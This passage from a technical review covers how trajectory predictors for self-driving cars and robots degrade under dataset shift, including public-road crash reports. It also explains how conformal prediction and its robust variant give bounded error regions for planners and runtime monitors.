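The divergence between the two datasets depends on which one is used for training. It was 358 when models were trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, a smaller driving dataset from the US and Singapore, and 36,602 when the roles were reversed. The Waymo data cover most of what happens in nuScenes, but much of the Waymo data has no counterpart in nuScenes. Models trained on city traffic also had more difficulty on highways than models trained on highway traffic had in cities.

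Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and minADE was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs in the same order. A simple comparison of average speeds reached 0.62. The divergence worked well for choosing a training dataset. Picking the dataset with the lowest divergence gave an average error 0.10 metres above that of the best possible choice. The gap was 0.34 metres when picking the dataset with the closest average speed, and 0.98 metres when picking the largest dataset.

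The correlation may partly reflect obvious differences between datasets. Five contain only pedestrians, and 190 of the 552 pairs combine one of these with one of the other 19. The correlation also uses the error itself rather than the growth in error, so it is affected by test datasets that are difficult for every model.

The divergence can't detect pure concept shift. Westny and colleagues calculate the summary from the observed history and the map, so the divergence between two datasets with the same histories and maps would be zero even if their futures differed. The usual and braking cars, for example, would have the same summary.

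### Pedestrians on an unfamiliar campus

A simpler predictor can also transfer better for pedestrians. *TRAJEVO* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write and repeatedly improve short prediction programs, starting from the constant-velocity model. One of the resulting programs produces 20 paths by extending the recent motion with random variation. It turns some paths, steers others away from neighbours and slows the last two. The finished program runs without the language model.

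The programs were developed on the ETH and UCY pedestrian recordings and tested on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which they had never used. The table compares predictors that all had four of the five ETH and UCY scenes available for training, with Zara2 held out. It gives each predictor's minADE over up to 20 predicted paths.

| Predictor | Zara2 (m) | Stanford (px) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, one path | 0.33 | 18.8 |
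| Constant velocity, random variation | 0.28 | 16.3 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.18 | 46.8 |
| MoFlow | 0.12 | 17.3 |
| EigenTrajectory | 0.14 | 14.5 |
| TrajEvo | 0.27 | 12.2 |

MoFlow's error was less than half of TrajEvo's on Zara2 but 41% higher than TrajEvo's on the Stanford data. Trajectron++ did far worse on the Stanford data than even a single constant-velocity path. But EigenTrajectory, also a learned model, beat both versions of constant velocity under the same shift.

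Zhao, Hua and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 20% on the unseen data over both traditional and deep learning methods. In their averages over the five training splits, the lead over EigenTrajectory is smaller, at 13% in minADE and 7% in minFDE. The pedestrian recordings used for training are in metres and the Stanford results are in pixels, so the change of scale may also have contributed to the networks' errors if the researchers did not correct for it.

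### What this means for LSTMs, SVMs and ARIMA

Few studies test LSTMs directly across datasets, and those that do rarely report the position error both before and after the shift. *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios* (2021) trained Social LSTM on one group of German highways from the highD dataset and tested it on another. On one of the paper's displacement measures, Social LSTM had an average error of 1.31 metres and a final error of 2.61 metres, compared with 1.20 and 2.37 for a constant-velocity model. Social LSTM received only two positions a second, so the unfamiliar roads may not be the only reason it did slightly worse.

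Models failed more clearly when they were moved to another country. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) took models trained on highD to forecast the speeds of vehicles travelling in a line, and tested them on two American highways without retraining them or adjusting how they scaled their inputs. An LSTM model had the lowest speed error on highD, but its mean error was 3.3 metres per second on US 101 and 3.7 on Interstate 80. The paper's own model, which includes physical constraints, had errors of about 1.3 on both. A speed error of 3.3 metres per second in the same direction for 5 seconds would put the forecast position more than 16 metres off.

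In another example, the plain LSTM's ADE on the pedestrian Hotel scene was nearly six times its average on the other four scenes.

A literature search found no study that trained an ARIMA model or support vector regression on one driving dataset and measured position errors on another. Deng's SVM is the closest case. It was trained on simulated lane changes and tested on real ones, but it predicted labels rather than positions.

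The limit from concept shift in the transformer results applies in full to all four older kinds of model, but the percentages don't carry over, because much of what changed in these tests was information that the older models never receive. For example, a new road layout can cause errors in a model that uses a map. An ARIMA model doesn't use one, but it can still fail if the new roads make cars move differently.

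Of Navarro and colleagues' models, the track-only baseline has inputs most similar to those of a basic LSTM. Its final error changed by between −5% and +12%, so a positions-only model may be inaccurate but have a fairly stable error under such shifts. Under a shift in speed, however, the error depends on the model's form. An ARIMA model with two rounds of differencing correctly extrapolates any steady speed, a Gaussian SVM may revert to predicting a typical step, and an LSTM's output has a fixed limit.

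Best-of-six errors are also a poor measure of these models, which mostly predict one path. For QCNet, moving from Argoverse 2 to Waymo data raised the final error from 0.70 to 1.02 metres with six paths, but from 2.30 to 3.37 metres with one. The percentage increase is about the same, but a planner that depends on one path has to allow for about three times as much extra error.

### Failures on public roads

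Official filings describe several crashes in which a self-driving car wrongly predicted another road user's movement. The filings don't specify the type of model involved, so they aren't evidence for or against LSTMs or any other design.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. Its label for her alternated between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and whenever the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

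A predictor that loses the history in this way can't apply the constant-velocity model, which needs two positions. Training the predictor better would not have fixed that by itself. The Board said the probable cause of the crash was that the human operator was looking at a phone instead of the road, and it named Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

Cruise recalled 300 vehicles in April 2023 after one of its cars hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car first detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section blocked its view of the front one. The system kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section, so the car braked too late when the rear section slowed.

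Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 after two collisions, minutes apart, with the same pickup truck in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, across two lanes. Waymo concluded that its software had predicted the pickup's motion wrongly because the pickup faced a different direction from the tow truck. Heading is usually a useful input, but here it was misleading, and a constant-velocity forecast from positions alone might have done better.

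In May 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled 270 vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas. A car was approaching the robotaxi's lane from the side, and the software predicted that the car would keep moving. The robotaxi slowed and steered to pass it, but the other driver stopped, and the robotaxi could not brake in time. The car's motion before it stopped was consistent with either stopping or continuing.

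## How a safety guarantee is built on prediction errors

A planner needs a bound on the forecast error to keep a safe distance from another road user. Conformal prediction computes this bound from the predictor's errors on a calibration set of trajectories kept out of training. The error on a new trajectory stays within the bound with a chosen probability, provided that conditions have not changed since the calibration trajectories were recorded.

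### From errors to a radius

The engineer first chooses a failure probability δ, the permitted chance that the true position falls outside the prediction region. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version of the method, split conformal prediction. For a forecast of one future position, it has five steps:

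1. Train the predictor on one set of trajectories, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on K calibration trajectories and compute a nonconformity score for each, usually the distance between the forecast and true positions.
3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score in place p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the radius C.
5. For a new agent, draw a circle of radius C around the forecast position. The circle is the prediction region.

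Suppose the 2-second-ahead predictions for nine calibration cars have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 10 metres, the last for a car that braked.

| Failure probability δ | Place p | Radius C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 1.4 m |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 m |
| 0.05 | 10 | None |

With δ = 0.05, the formula gives tenth place, but there are only nine scores. The usual convention is to add an infinite score to the end of the list, which makes the region the whole plane. That region certainly contains the car, but a planner can't use it.

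A finite radius requires (K + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ K, which rearranges to

K ≥ 1/δ − 1.

This requires at least 19 calibration trajectories for δ = 0.05, 99 for δ = 0.01, and 999 for δ = 0.001. With the minimum number, the radius is the largest error in the calibration set, so a single braking car can determine how much room the robot leaves around everyone.

### Why the bound holds

The proof needs the K calibration trajectories and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) names drift over time and correlation between data points as common reasons why real data do not. The successive positions of one car are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would produce a physically impossible path.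 Conformal prediction for trajectories therefore usually treats each whole trajectory as a single data point.

Let R₀ be the score of the new trajectory. The predictor is fixed, so exchangeable trajectories give exchangeable scores. If there are no ties, R₀ is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places when all the scores are ranked together. It is no larger than C exactly when it takes one of the first p places, so

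P(R₀ ≤ C) = p/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, rounding up adds less than 1/(K + 1) to it, so the coverage is close to its target when the calibration set is large.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it requires that the predictor was not trained on the calibration trajectories. Otherwise, the predictor's errors on them would tend to be unusually small, and its error on the new trajectory would rank too high too often.

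The probability in the proof averages over possible calibration sets as well as new trajectories, but an engineer has only one calibration set. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) note that the coverage for one fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution centred around the target. For a target of 95% and 19 calibration trajectories, about one calibration set in seven gives a radius that covers fewer than 90% of new cases. The standard deviation of the coverage is about 1.5 percentage points with 199 trajectories and about 0.7 with 999.

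### Covering the whole horizon

A robot has to avoid a pedestrian at every step of its path. If the prediction region for each step has a 95% probability of containing the pedestrian's position, the probability that all the regions do can be below 95%.

The simplest solution is to split δ equally across the H steps and compute a separate radius for each one with a failure probability of δ/H. The chance that at least one region fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

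P(at least one step fails) ≤ δ/H + … + δ/H = δ.

This holds regardless of how errors at different steps depend on each other, but it is conservative. The sum is exact only if no trajectory fails at more than one step. A car that brakes unexpectedly usually stays outside its regions for several steps in a row. Splitting also requires many more calibration trajectories, because each radius must be finite at the smaller failure probability.

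| Steps in the horizon | Minimum K when splitting δ = 0.05 | Minimum K with one score for the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 12 | 239 | 19 |
| 20 | 399 | 19 |
| 200 | 3,999 | 19 |

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid splitting by giving each trajectory a single score, its largest weighted error:

R = max(α₁e(1), α₂e(2), …, α_H e(H)),

where e(k) is the distance between the forecast and true positions at step k. One conformal calculation on these scores gives C, and the radius at step k is C/αₖ. If the score is at most C, every error is within its radius, so the bound holds for the whole path at once.

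The weights matter because errors usually grow with time. With equal weights, nearly every score would come from the last step, and the region would be as wide after half a second as at the end. Suppose instead that the score divides each error by the typical error at that step, and that the typical errors at four steps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. The constant-velocity prediction for the braking car has errors of 1, 3, 6 and 10 metres, so the ratios are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the score is the largest, 5. If calibration gives C = 2, the radii are twice the typical errors, or 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres.

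The engineer must choose the weights and calculate C from different trajectories, because the score has to be fixed before calibration. Cleaveland and colleagues find the weights that make C smallest on a separate group of trajectories. In tests with pedestrians and a simulated F-16, their regions were much smaller than those from splitting δ.

### Keeping a robot clear of pedestrians

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these regions into a model predictive controller. This type of controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again using new observations. If the robot must stay at least r metres from a pedestrian, its planned position q at step k has to satisfy

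‖q − x̂ₜ₊ₖ‖ ≥ r + Cₖ,

where x̂ₜ₊ₖ is the pedestrian's forecast position. As long as the forecast error is at most Cₖ, the pedestrian can be at most Cₖ metres nearer to the robot than forecast, which still leaves r metres between them.

On the straight road in the three-car example, the constant-velocity forecast puts the car ahead at 40 metres after 2 seconds. With a radius of 4 metres and a required gap of 2 metres, a robot following the car may plan to be at most 34 metres along the road at that time. If the car brakes and stops at 30 metres, that plan is unsafe, and the robot has to detect that the car is moving less at each step and replan in time.

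Because the robot replans after carrying out only the first step of each plan, its safety depends on the one-step-ahead regions. The wider regions further ahead help keep later plans possible. Lindemann and colleagues split δ across the T steps of a run and prove that the robot keeps its distance throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the controller finds an acceptable plan every time. If the regions leave no free path, the proof no longer applies, so very wide regions can be a safety problem.

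The proof also assumes that the robot's actions don't change how the pedestrians move. Lindemann and colleagues say this is approximately true of a car that drives conservatively, but may fail when a robot comes too close to someone.

#### Three simulated pedestrians

Their first test used three simulated people from ORCA, a simulator of pedestrians avoiding collisions with one another. They generated 4,500 scenes and used 2,000 to train a Social LSTM, 2,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. They aimed for 95% coverage over 20 steps, or 2.5 seconds. The score was the largest error among the three pedestrians, so one radius at each step applied to all of them.

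The regions contained the whole path in 498 of the 500 test scenes (99.6%). This met the target, but the regions were wider than necessary because splitting δ over 20 steps set each radius at the fifth-largest of 2,000 calibration errors. Replanning recovered some of the lost efficiency. The controller's objective, which penalised high speeds, averaged 367 with replanning and 414 when the robot followed its first plan to the end (lower is better).

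#### A car at a busy intersection

The second test used the driving simulator CARLA, with a car crossing an intersection among four pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. Twice a second, the car planned its path for the next 5 seconds. It broke the distance rule in one of the 100 runs, and the one-step-ahead regions contained the pedestrians' actual positions 99.985% of the time, above the required 99.83%.

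The paper presents the single violation as confirming the theorem, but the test departed from the theorem's conditions. Each run lasted 60 steps, while the calculation split δ over only 30 because calibration data were limited. Over 60 steps, the same radii would give a 90% guarantee instead of 95%. For each number of steps ahead, the controller also used the smallest of the radii calculated for different times in the run. Lindemann and colleagues also let the planner relax the distance rule when it could not find a plan, because its simple vehicle model did not quite match the simulated car.

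The simulation result is still encouraging. One violation in 100 runs is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 5%. But the pedestrians followed trajectories collected in advance, so they apparently couldn't react to the car. The assumption that pedestrians don't react is the one most likely to fail on a street.

### Checking a written rule during operation

A runtime monitor warns that the system may be about to break a rule but, unlike a planner, does not change the path. For runtime verification, Lindemann and colleagues express the rule in signal temporal logic and compute its robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies it. Negative robustness means the trajectory breaks the rule. If the rule is that an aircraft must stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds, the robustness is its lowest altitude in that time minus 750.

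Their direct method uses the predictor's overestimate of the robustness as the nonconformity score:

R = predicted robustness − true robustness.

The monitor declares a run safe only if the predicted robustness exceeds C. For example, if the predicted lowest altitude is 900 metres, the predicted robustness is 150 metres, and the monitor can declare the run safe if C is 100 metres but not if it is 200. Each trajectory has only one score, so δ does not need to be split.

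The indirect method calculates a region for every future step and checks the rule against the worst position in each region. This is more conservative and needs more calibration data, but it shows which part of the rule is at risk and when, which could help a planner correct the problem.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the direct method on a simulated F-16 and on a simulated car in a long left turn, using LSTMs and δ = 0.05 for both. They trained on 1,520 trajectories for the F-16. For the car, they compared a controller that imitates a driver with one that uses a learned safety constraint called a control barrier function, training on 700 trajectories for each controller. The lane rule limits how far the car may stray from the lane centre, and the recovery rule requires it to return towards the centre within seconds of straying.

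| System and rule | Calibration trajectories | Score within the bound | No unsafe run declared safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, altitude | 5,680 | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Imitation controller, lane | 200 | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Barrier controller, lane | 200 | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Imitation controller, recovery | 200 | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Barrier controller, recovery | 200 | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

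The score of 92 out of 100 is below the target, but chance can easily produce a difference of that size with 200 calibration trajectories and 100 tests. The last column somewhat overstates the monitor's performance. Every run that the monitor did not declare safe counts as correct, so a monitor that never declared anything safe would score 100 out of 100.

Under the guarantee, at most 5% of all runs should be unsafe but declared safe by the monitor. The error rate can be higher among the runs declared safe. If the monitor declares only half of all runs safe, up to 10% of those declarations could be wrong.

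The indirect method also passed all 100 F-16 tests, but its robustness estimates were more conservative. With δ split across 200 steps, the radius at each step is the largest error among all 5,680 calibration trajectories. Lindemann and colleagues did not try the indirect method on the car, because 200 calibration trajectories were too few.

### Why any of the four predictors will do

The proof of the bound works for any predictor, so a region around an ARIMA forecast has the same guaranteed coverage as one around an LSTM's. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia, 2024) lists LSTMs, transformers and autoregressive moving average models as possible predictors for its conformal method. The guarantee still holds if an engineer refits an ARIMA model to each agent's history, as long as the same fitting procedure applies to the calibration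 trajectories and the new one, because the refitting is then part of a fixed rule that turns a history into a forecast.

For an SVM that predicts manoeuvres, the nonconformity score can be 1 minus the probability the SVM assigns to the true manoeuvre. The prediction region is then a set of labels, such as "keep lane" and "change left", that contains the true manoeuvre with probability at least 1 − δ.

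A poor predictor makes the regions larger but does not lower their coverage. ARIMA(0,1,0) without a constant term predicts that a moving car will stay where it is. If every calibration car holds a steady speed between 4 and 6 metres per step, the errors after four steps are between 16 and 24 metres. The conformal radius can then be as large as 24 metres, which gives a region covering 48 metres of road. A constant-velocity model predicts the same cars' positions almost exactly, so its region can be tiny and still valid, leaving a planner much more room.

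Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point with an extreme case, in which the scores are random noise and the region becomes a random selection of possible answers, just large enough to reach the target coverage. Lindemann and colleagues also found that poorly trained LSTMs led to larger regions in the tests on the simulated car.

### Coverage is an average over situations

Zhou and colleagues give the example of pedestrians crossing a street at night. Of these, 90% are sober and walk predictably, and 10% are intoxicated and walk erratically. A method can reach 90% coverage by covering every sober pedestrian and no intoxicated one, even though a car most needs to allow for the intoxicated ones.

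The rarer a situation is, the less its failures affect the average. A larger calibration set would estimate that average more precisely but would not protect the intoxicated pedestrians any better.

An engineer can calibrate separately for each kind of situation. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the ranking proof within groups, so each group gets its own radius and guarantee. But every group needs at least 19 trajectories for δ = 0.05. Collecting 19 examples of a situation that occurs in 2% of encounters takes about 950 recorded encounters on average.

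The system also has to identify an agent's group before it makes the forecast. A car's sensors may not show that a pedestrian is intoxicated, and no grouping based on histories could give the usual car and the braking car different radii.

Where the history does show how hard an agent is to predict, the score can account for this. If a recurrent network returns a standard deviation σ with each forecast, the engineer can divide the error by σ to get the score. The radius becomes C · σ, so the region is wider where the forecast is less certain. Calibration corrects σ if it is too small or too large on average, but it can't make the network detect a danger it has not learned.

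Zhou and colleagues compared three methods: splitting δ, using a single score based on the largest normalised error, and their own adaptive method, which widens or narrows the band as each track unfolds. They used 1,291 pedestrians from ORCA over 20 steps and added extra noise to the paths of 10% of them. All three methods reached the 90% target on average. Splitting δ gave bands too wide to be useful. The largest-error score gave every pedestrian much the same band and covered the erratic ones less often than the adaptive method did. The theorem behind the adaptive method guarantees only average coverage, so its better coverage of erratic pedestrians is an experimental result.

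### What happens when the errors grow

Suppose a predictor's errors along the road are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and a large calibration set gives a radius that covers 80% of them. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean, so the radius is 1.28 × 3, or about 3.8 metres. If traffic then becomes less predictable and the standard deviation rises to 3.5 metres, the same radius spans only 1.10 standard deviations, and coverage falls to about 73%.

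| Target coverage | Radius | Coverage after the change | Increase in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.8 m | 73% | 1.4 times |
| 95% | 5.9 m | 91% | 1.9 times |
| 99% | 7.7 m | 97% | 2.7 times |

At a stricter target, the same change raises the failure rate by fewer percentage points but by a larger factor. A system designed to fail in 1% of cases would fail in nearly 3%. The software would still report the same radius, because the calculation doesn't use the new errors.

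The general limit on this loss is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If P is the distribution of calibration scores and Q the distribution of scores in use, then

coverage in use ≥ 1 − δ − TV(P, Q).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives a short proof. The probability of any event differs between P and Q by at most their total variation distance, and this includes the event that the score is no larger than a given radius. The bound still holds after averaging over possible calibration sets.

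For standard deviations of 3 and 3.5 metres, the distance is about 0.074, so the result guarantees coverage of at least 72.6%. The actual coverage is 72.8%.

Coverage depends on the distance between the scores, which Barber and colleagues show can be much smaller than the distance between the data. The choice of predictor therefore affects coverage once conditions change. Suppose every car now moves 10 metres per step, like the faster car, instead of 4 to 6. The new histories do not overlap with the old ones, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. But ARIMA(0,2,0) forecasts steady cars equally well at any speed, so its errors stay the same and its coverage does not fall. The error at 2 seconds would be 20 metres for the SVM with a Gaussian kernel and at least 12 metres for the LSTM limited to steps of 7 metres. If their calibrated radius were 4 metres, their coverage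 would fall to zero.

Under concept shift, the choice of predictor gives much less protection. Suppose δ = 0.1 and 5% of cars with the usual history braked in the calibration data. With enough calibration trajectories, the radius around a constant-velocity forecast only needs to allow for the steady cars, and coverage is 95%. After the council puts up the stop sign, 90% of the cars brake and coverage falls to 10%. The score distributions are 0.85 apart, so the general result guarantees only 5% coverage. No other single-path predictor using the same histories could cover both kinds of car with a radius below 5 metres.

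A bound based on the total variation distance can also be too loose. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces that distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance compares only how often scores fall below each radius, which is all that coverage depends on. In one of the paper's examples, the bound based on total variation gives no useful guarantee, while the new bound allows an interval with 90% coverage in the limit of large samples. In the example with standard deviations of 3 and 3.5 metres, the two distances are equal, so the new bound would not improve the guarantee.

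Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction stayed far below its 90% target for a long stretch of real data on electricity use in Australia. An engineer who knew the total variation distance in advance could choose a wider radius to compensate. But Correia and Louizos consider the distance impractical to estimate without the densities of both distributions, and there are no scores from the new conditions before deployment.

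## Guarantees that allow for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction keeps coverage at its target after a distribution shift, as long as the shift is no larger than a limit the engineer chose beforehand. The method doesn't change the predictor and needs no data from the new conditions. It sets the radius at a higher quantile of the calibration errors than standard conformal prediction does, which makes the prediction regions larger.

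Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Robust Validation*. To show the need for it, they built 95% intervals with ordinary conformal prediction on nine regression datasets, then reweighted the test data so that some inputs became more common. Even small covariate shifts of this kind often pushed coverage below 95%. Their method assumes only a limit on the size of the shift, so it covers both covariate shift and concept shift.

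### Taking a higher quantile

The shift bound ε is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the error distributions in calibration and in use, so a shift within this bound lowers the coverage of a fixed radius by at most ε. To ensure coverage of at least 1 − δ in use, the engineer picks a radius that covers 1 − δ + ε of the calibration errors.

In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the standard deviation rose from 3 to 3.5 metres, a total variation distance of about 0.074. For a target of 80%, the radius must cover 87.4% of the calibration errors, so it grows from about 3.8 to 4.6 metres. This larger radius covers about 81% of the new errors. With exact knowledge of the new distribution, the radius could have been 4.5 metres, only about 10 centimetres smaller.

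| Target coverage | Share of calibration errors to cover | Ordinary radius | Radius with ε = 0.074 | Coverage after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 87.4% | 3.8 m | 4.6 m | 81% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 4.9 m | 6.7 m | 94% |
| 95% | 102.4% | 5.9 m | None | – |

The allowance is more wasteful at 90%, where a radius of 5.8 metres would have been enough. At 95%, the calculation requires a radius that covers more than 100% of the errors, so no finite radius is large enough.

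With K calibration trajectories, the radius is the error in place

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

This radius covers a new error from the calibration conditions with probability at least 1 − δ + ε, by the ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction. The shift can lower that probability by at most ε, so it remains at least 1 − δ. Cauchois and colleagues prove their theorems for a family of distance measures that excludes total variation, but the argument here holds for total variation.

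If an engineer underestimates the shift, coverage falls below its target by at most the difference between the true distance and ε. For example, if the true distance is 0.10 and ε was set to 0.07, coverage is at most 3 percentage points below the target.

### When no finite radius exists

The radius is finite only if place p is in the list, so (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε) can't exceed K. In their 2023 work on runtime verification, Zhao and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The shift bound must be smaller than the failure probability, ε < δ, and the calibration set must satisfy

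K ≥ (1 − δ + ε)/(δ − ε).

If ε is at least δ, more calibration data cannot help. A shift of that size could make the prediction errors arbitrarily large in a fraction δ of cases, and the errors measured during calibration can't rule this out.

| Shift bound ε | Minimum K for δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.03 | 49 |
| 0.04 | 99 |
| 0.049 | 999 |
| 0.05 or more | No K is enough |

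A stricter guarantee therefore tolerates less shift. A system that is allowed to fail once in a thousand cases needs a shift bound below 0.001. The new stop sign shifted the errors of the constant-velocity model by 0.85, so the method could give a finite radius there only for target coverages below 15%.

Splitting δ across a horizon of H steps makes the condition stricter still, because each step must then satisfy ε < δ/H. With δ = 0.05 and 20 steps, ε must be below 0.0025. Zhao and colleagues avoid the split by giving each trajectory a single score, as Cleaveland and colleagues do.

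The condition ε < δ is specific to total variation distance. Cauchois and colleagues work with f-divergences, which measure a shift by averaging a function f of the ratio between the new and old probability densities:

D = average over calibration conditions of f(new density / old density).

Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, while f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives a version of the chi-squared divergence. If the chi-squared divergence is at most ρ, the share β of calibration errors to cover is the solution of

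β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)) = 1 − δ.

In the normal example, ρ is about 0.036. For the 95% target, β is then 98.4%, which gives a radius of 7.2 metres and coverage of 96% after the change. Total variation gave no finite radius for the same shift, whereas this method gives one with at least about 60 calibration trajectories.

This works because the chi-squared divergence squares the density ratio, so a bound on it rules out shifts that make rare large errors much more common. Such a bound is a stronger assumption, and it fails completely if no calibration car produced a 10-metre error but some cars now do, because the divergence is then infinite and no value of ρ is large enough.

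### From trajectories to errors

An engineer may find it easier to limit how much the traffic changes than how much the predictor's errors change. The data processing inequality connects the two. It states that applying the same function to data from two distributions can't increase the distance between them:

TV(errors in calibration, errors in use) ≤ TV(trajectories in calibration, trajectories in use).

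For total variation, the proof takes one step. The predictor is fixed, so its error is a function of the whole trajectory, and the trajectories with an error below 4 metres form a set. The probability of that set changes by at most the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions. A shift bound on trajectories is therefore valid for any predictor and any nonconformity score, including the robustness score used in runtime verification.

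However, a bound on the shift in trajectories can be too large to use. In the earlier example where every car speeds up to 10 metres per step, the trajectory distributions are at distance 1, so no target coverage gives a finite radius. A bound on the shift in the errors of ARIMA(0,2,0) could still be zero. Measuring the shift in the errors gives smaller regions, but the result then applies only to one predictor and one score.

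### A simulated aircraft and a robot arm

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. They recorded one flight and made many trajectories from it by adding random noise to the height at every time step. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 in the calibration data and 3.5 in the test data. An LSTM trained on 500 trajectories forecast the last five steps, and the target coverage was 80%.

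They estimated the shift from 1,000 trajectories of each kind and set ε = 0.142. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, this makes the bound the 1,885th smallest score instead of the 1,601st. In 50 repetitions with 100 test trajectories each, the direct method for runtime verification reached 80% coverage only with the allowance for shift. The indirect method reached 80% without it, because its regions for the separate steps were already wider than necessary.

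Zhao and colleagues state their assumption as a limit on the distance between trajectories, but their method gave a finite bound here only because they measured the shift in the scores instead. The rule covers 106 time steps, and slightly larger noise at each step adds up to a distance of roughly 0.7 between whole trajectories, far above δ = 0.2.

Their second test used a Franka robot arm in an NVIDIA simulator. The arm had to pick up a 3-centimetre box, show it to a human inspector without moving it too fast near them, and put it down at a set location. In the calibration data, the box started at a random point in a 20-by-20-centimetre square. In the test data, the square was shifted by 1 centimetre along each axis. The target was again 80%.

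This small move gave an estimated ε of 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect methods, whose coverage stayed above 80%. Both values exceed 0.05, so either would void a 95% guarantee. A human inspector would probably want more than 95%, and boxes in a real workshop move by more than a centimetre.

The estimate of 0.051 may exaggerate the shift. Zhao and colleagues took 800 trajectories from each set, smoothed the scores into two density curves and measured the area between them. Two samples of 800 scores from the same normal distribution would also differ by about 0.04 on average, with a common choice of smoothing. But an engineer who can't separate the shift from sampling noise still has to allow for both.

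A shift bound for the robot arm can also be calculated without any test data. The old and new squares overlap by (19/20)², or 90.25% of their area, so the distributions of starting positions are 0.0975 apart. If the arm treats a box at a given position as it did before, the data processing inequality makes 0.0975 a valid bound for everything that follows. This bound easily supports the 80% target, and it supports a 90% target with at least 399 calibration trajectories. The calculation requires knowing in advance where the boxes will be. It also doesn't account for failed grasps, which Zhao and colleagues left out. Leaving them out favours the arm, because a shift that made it drop more boxes would not have shown up in their test.

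### A drone swarm

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to groups of drones, using a simulator in which a swarm flies between 14 fixed obstacles. The swarm's reference speed was 6 in the calibration data and 5.9 in the test data, a change of less than 2%. An LSTM trained on 200 trajectories took the flight up to step 50 as input and predicted it up to step 120.

One rule required a single drone in a swarm of five to avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach its goal. Another rule also required this drone to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, directly or through other drones.

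| Rule | Number of drones | Estimated ε |
|---|---|---|
| Safe flight to the goal | 5 | 0.172 |
| Same, with contact to the ground | 5 | 0.140 |
| Same, with contact to the ground | 7 | 0.077 |
| Same, with contact to the ground | 10 | 0.145 |

For the single-drone rule, ordinary conformal prediction with the direct method again fell short of the 80% target, while coverage with the robust version centred above 80%. But the robust guarantee was near its limit. With ε = 0.172 and 500 calibration trajectories, the bound is the 487th smallest score, so only 13 trajectories scored higher. A 90% target would give no finite bound in three of the four cases, and a 95% target would give none in any case.

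The values of ε also follow no obvious pattern. They fall and then rise as the swarm grows, although the change in speed is the same. An engineer who measured ε with seven drones and reused that value for ten would have allowed for about half the shift needed.

Computing time could also matter for a monitor that runs during flight. With five drones, the direct method took 23 seconds to calibrate but 0.05 seconds to check a new trajectory. The indirect method based on position regions calibrated in 0.1 seconds but took 3.1 seconds per check, or 7.8 seconds with ten drones. A version that computes a bound for each part of the rule cut the check to 0.2 seconds or less. These times exclude the forecast.

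### Three predictors in the same monitor

The drone study also compared the LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same weights at successive points in the sequence. The target coverage was 70%. Zhao and colleagues estimated ε separately for each predictor and used the largest value, 0.217, for all three.

| Predictor | Accuracy of its forecasts | Coverage, direct method | Coverage, indirect methods |
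|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Slightly better than the LSTM | 0.69 | 1 |
| LSTM | Close to the CNN | 0.78 | 1 |
| Transformer | Worst | 0.87 | 1 |

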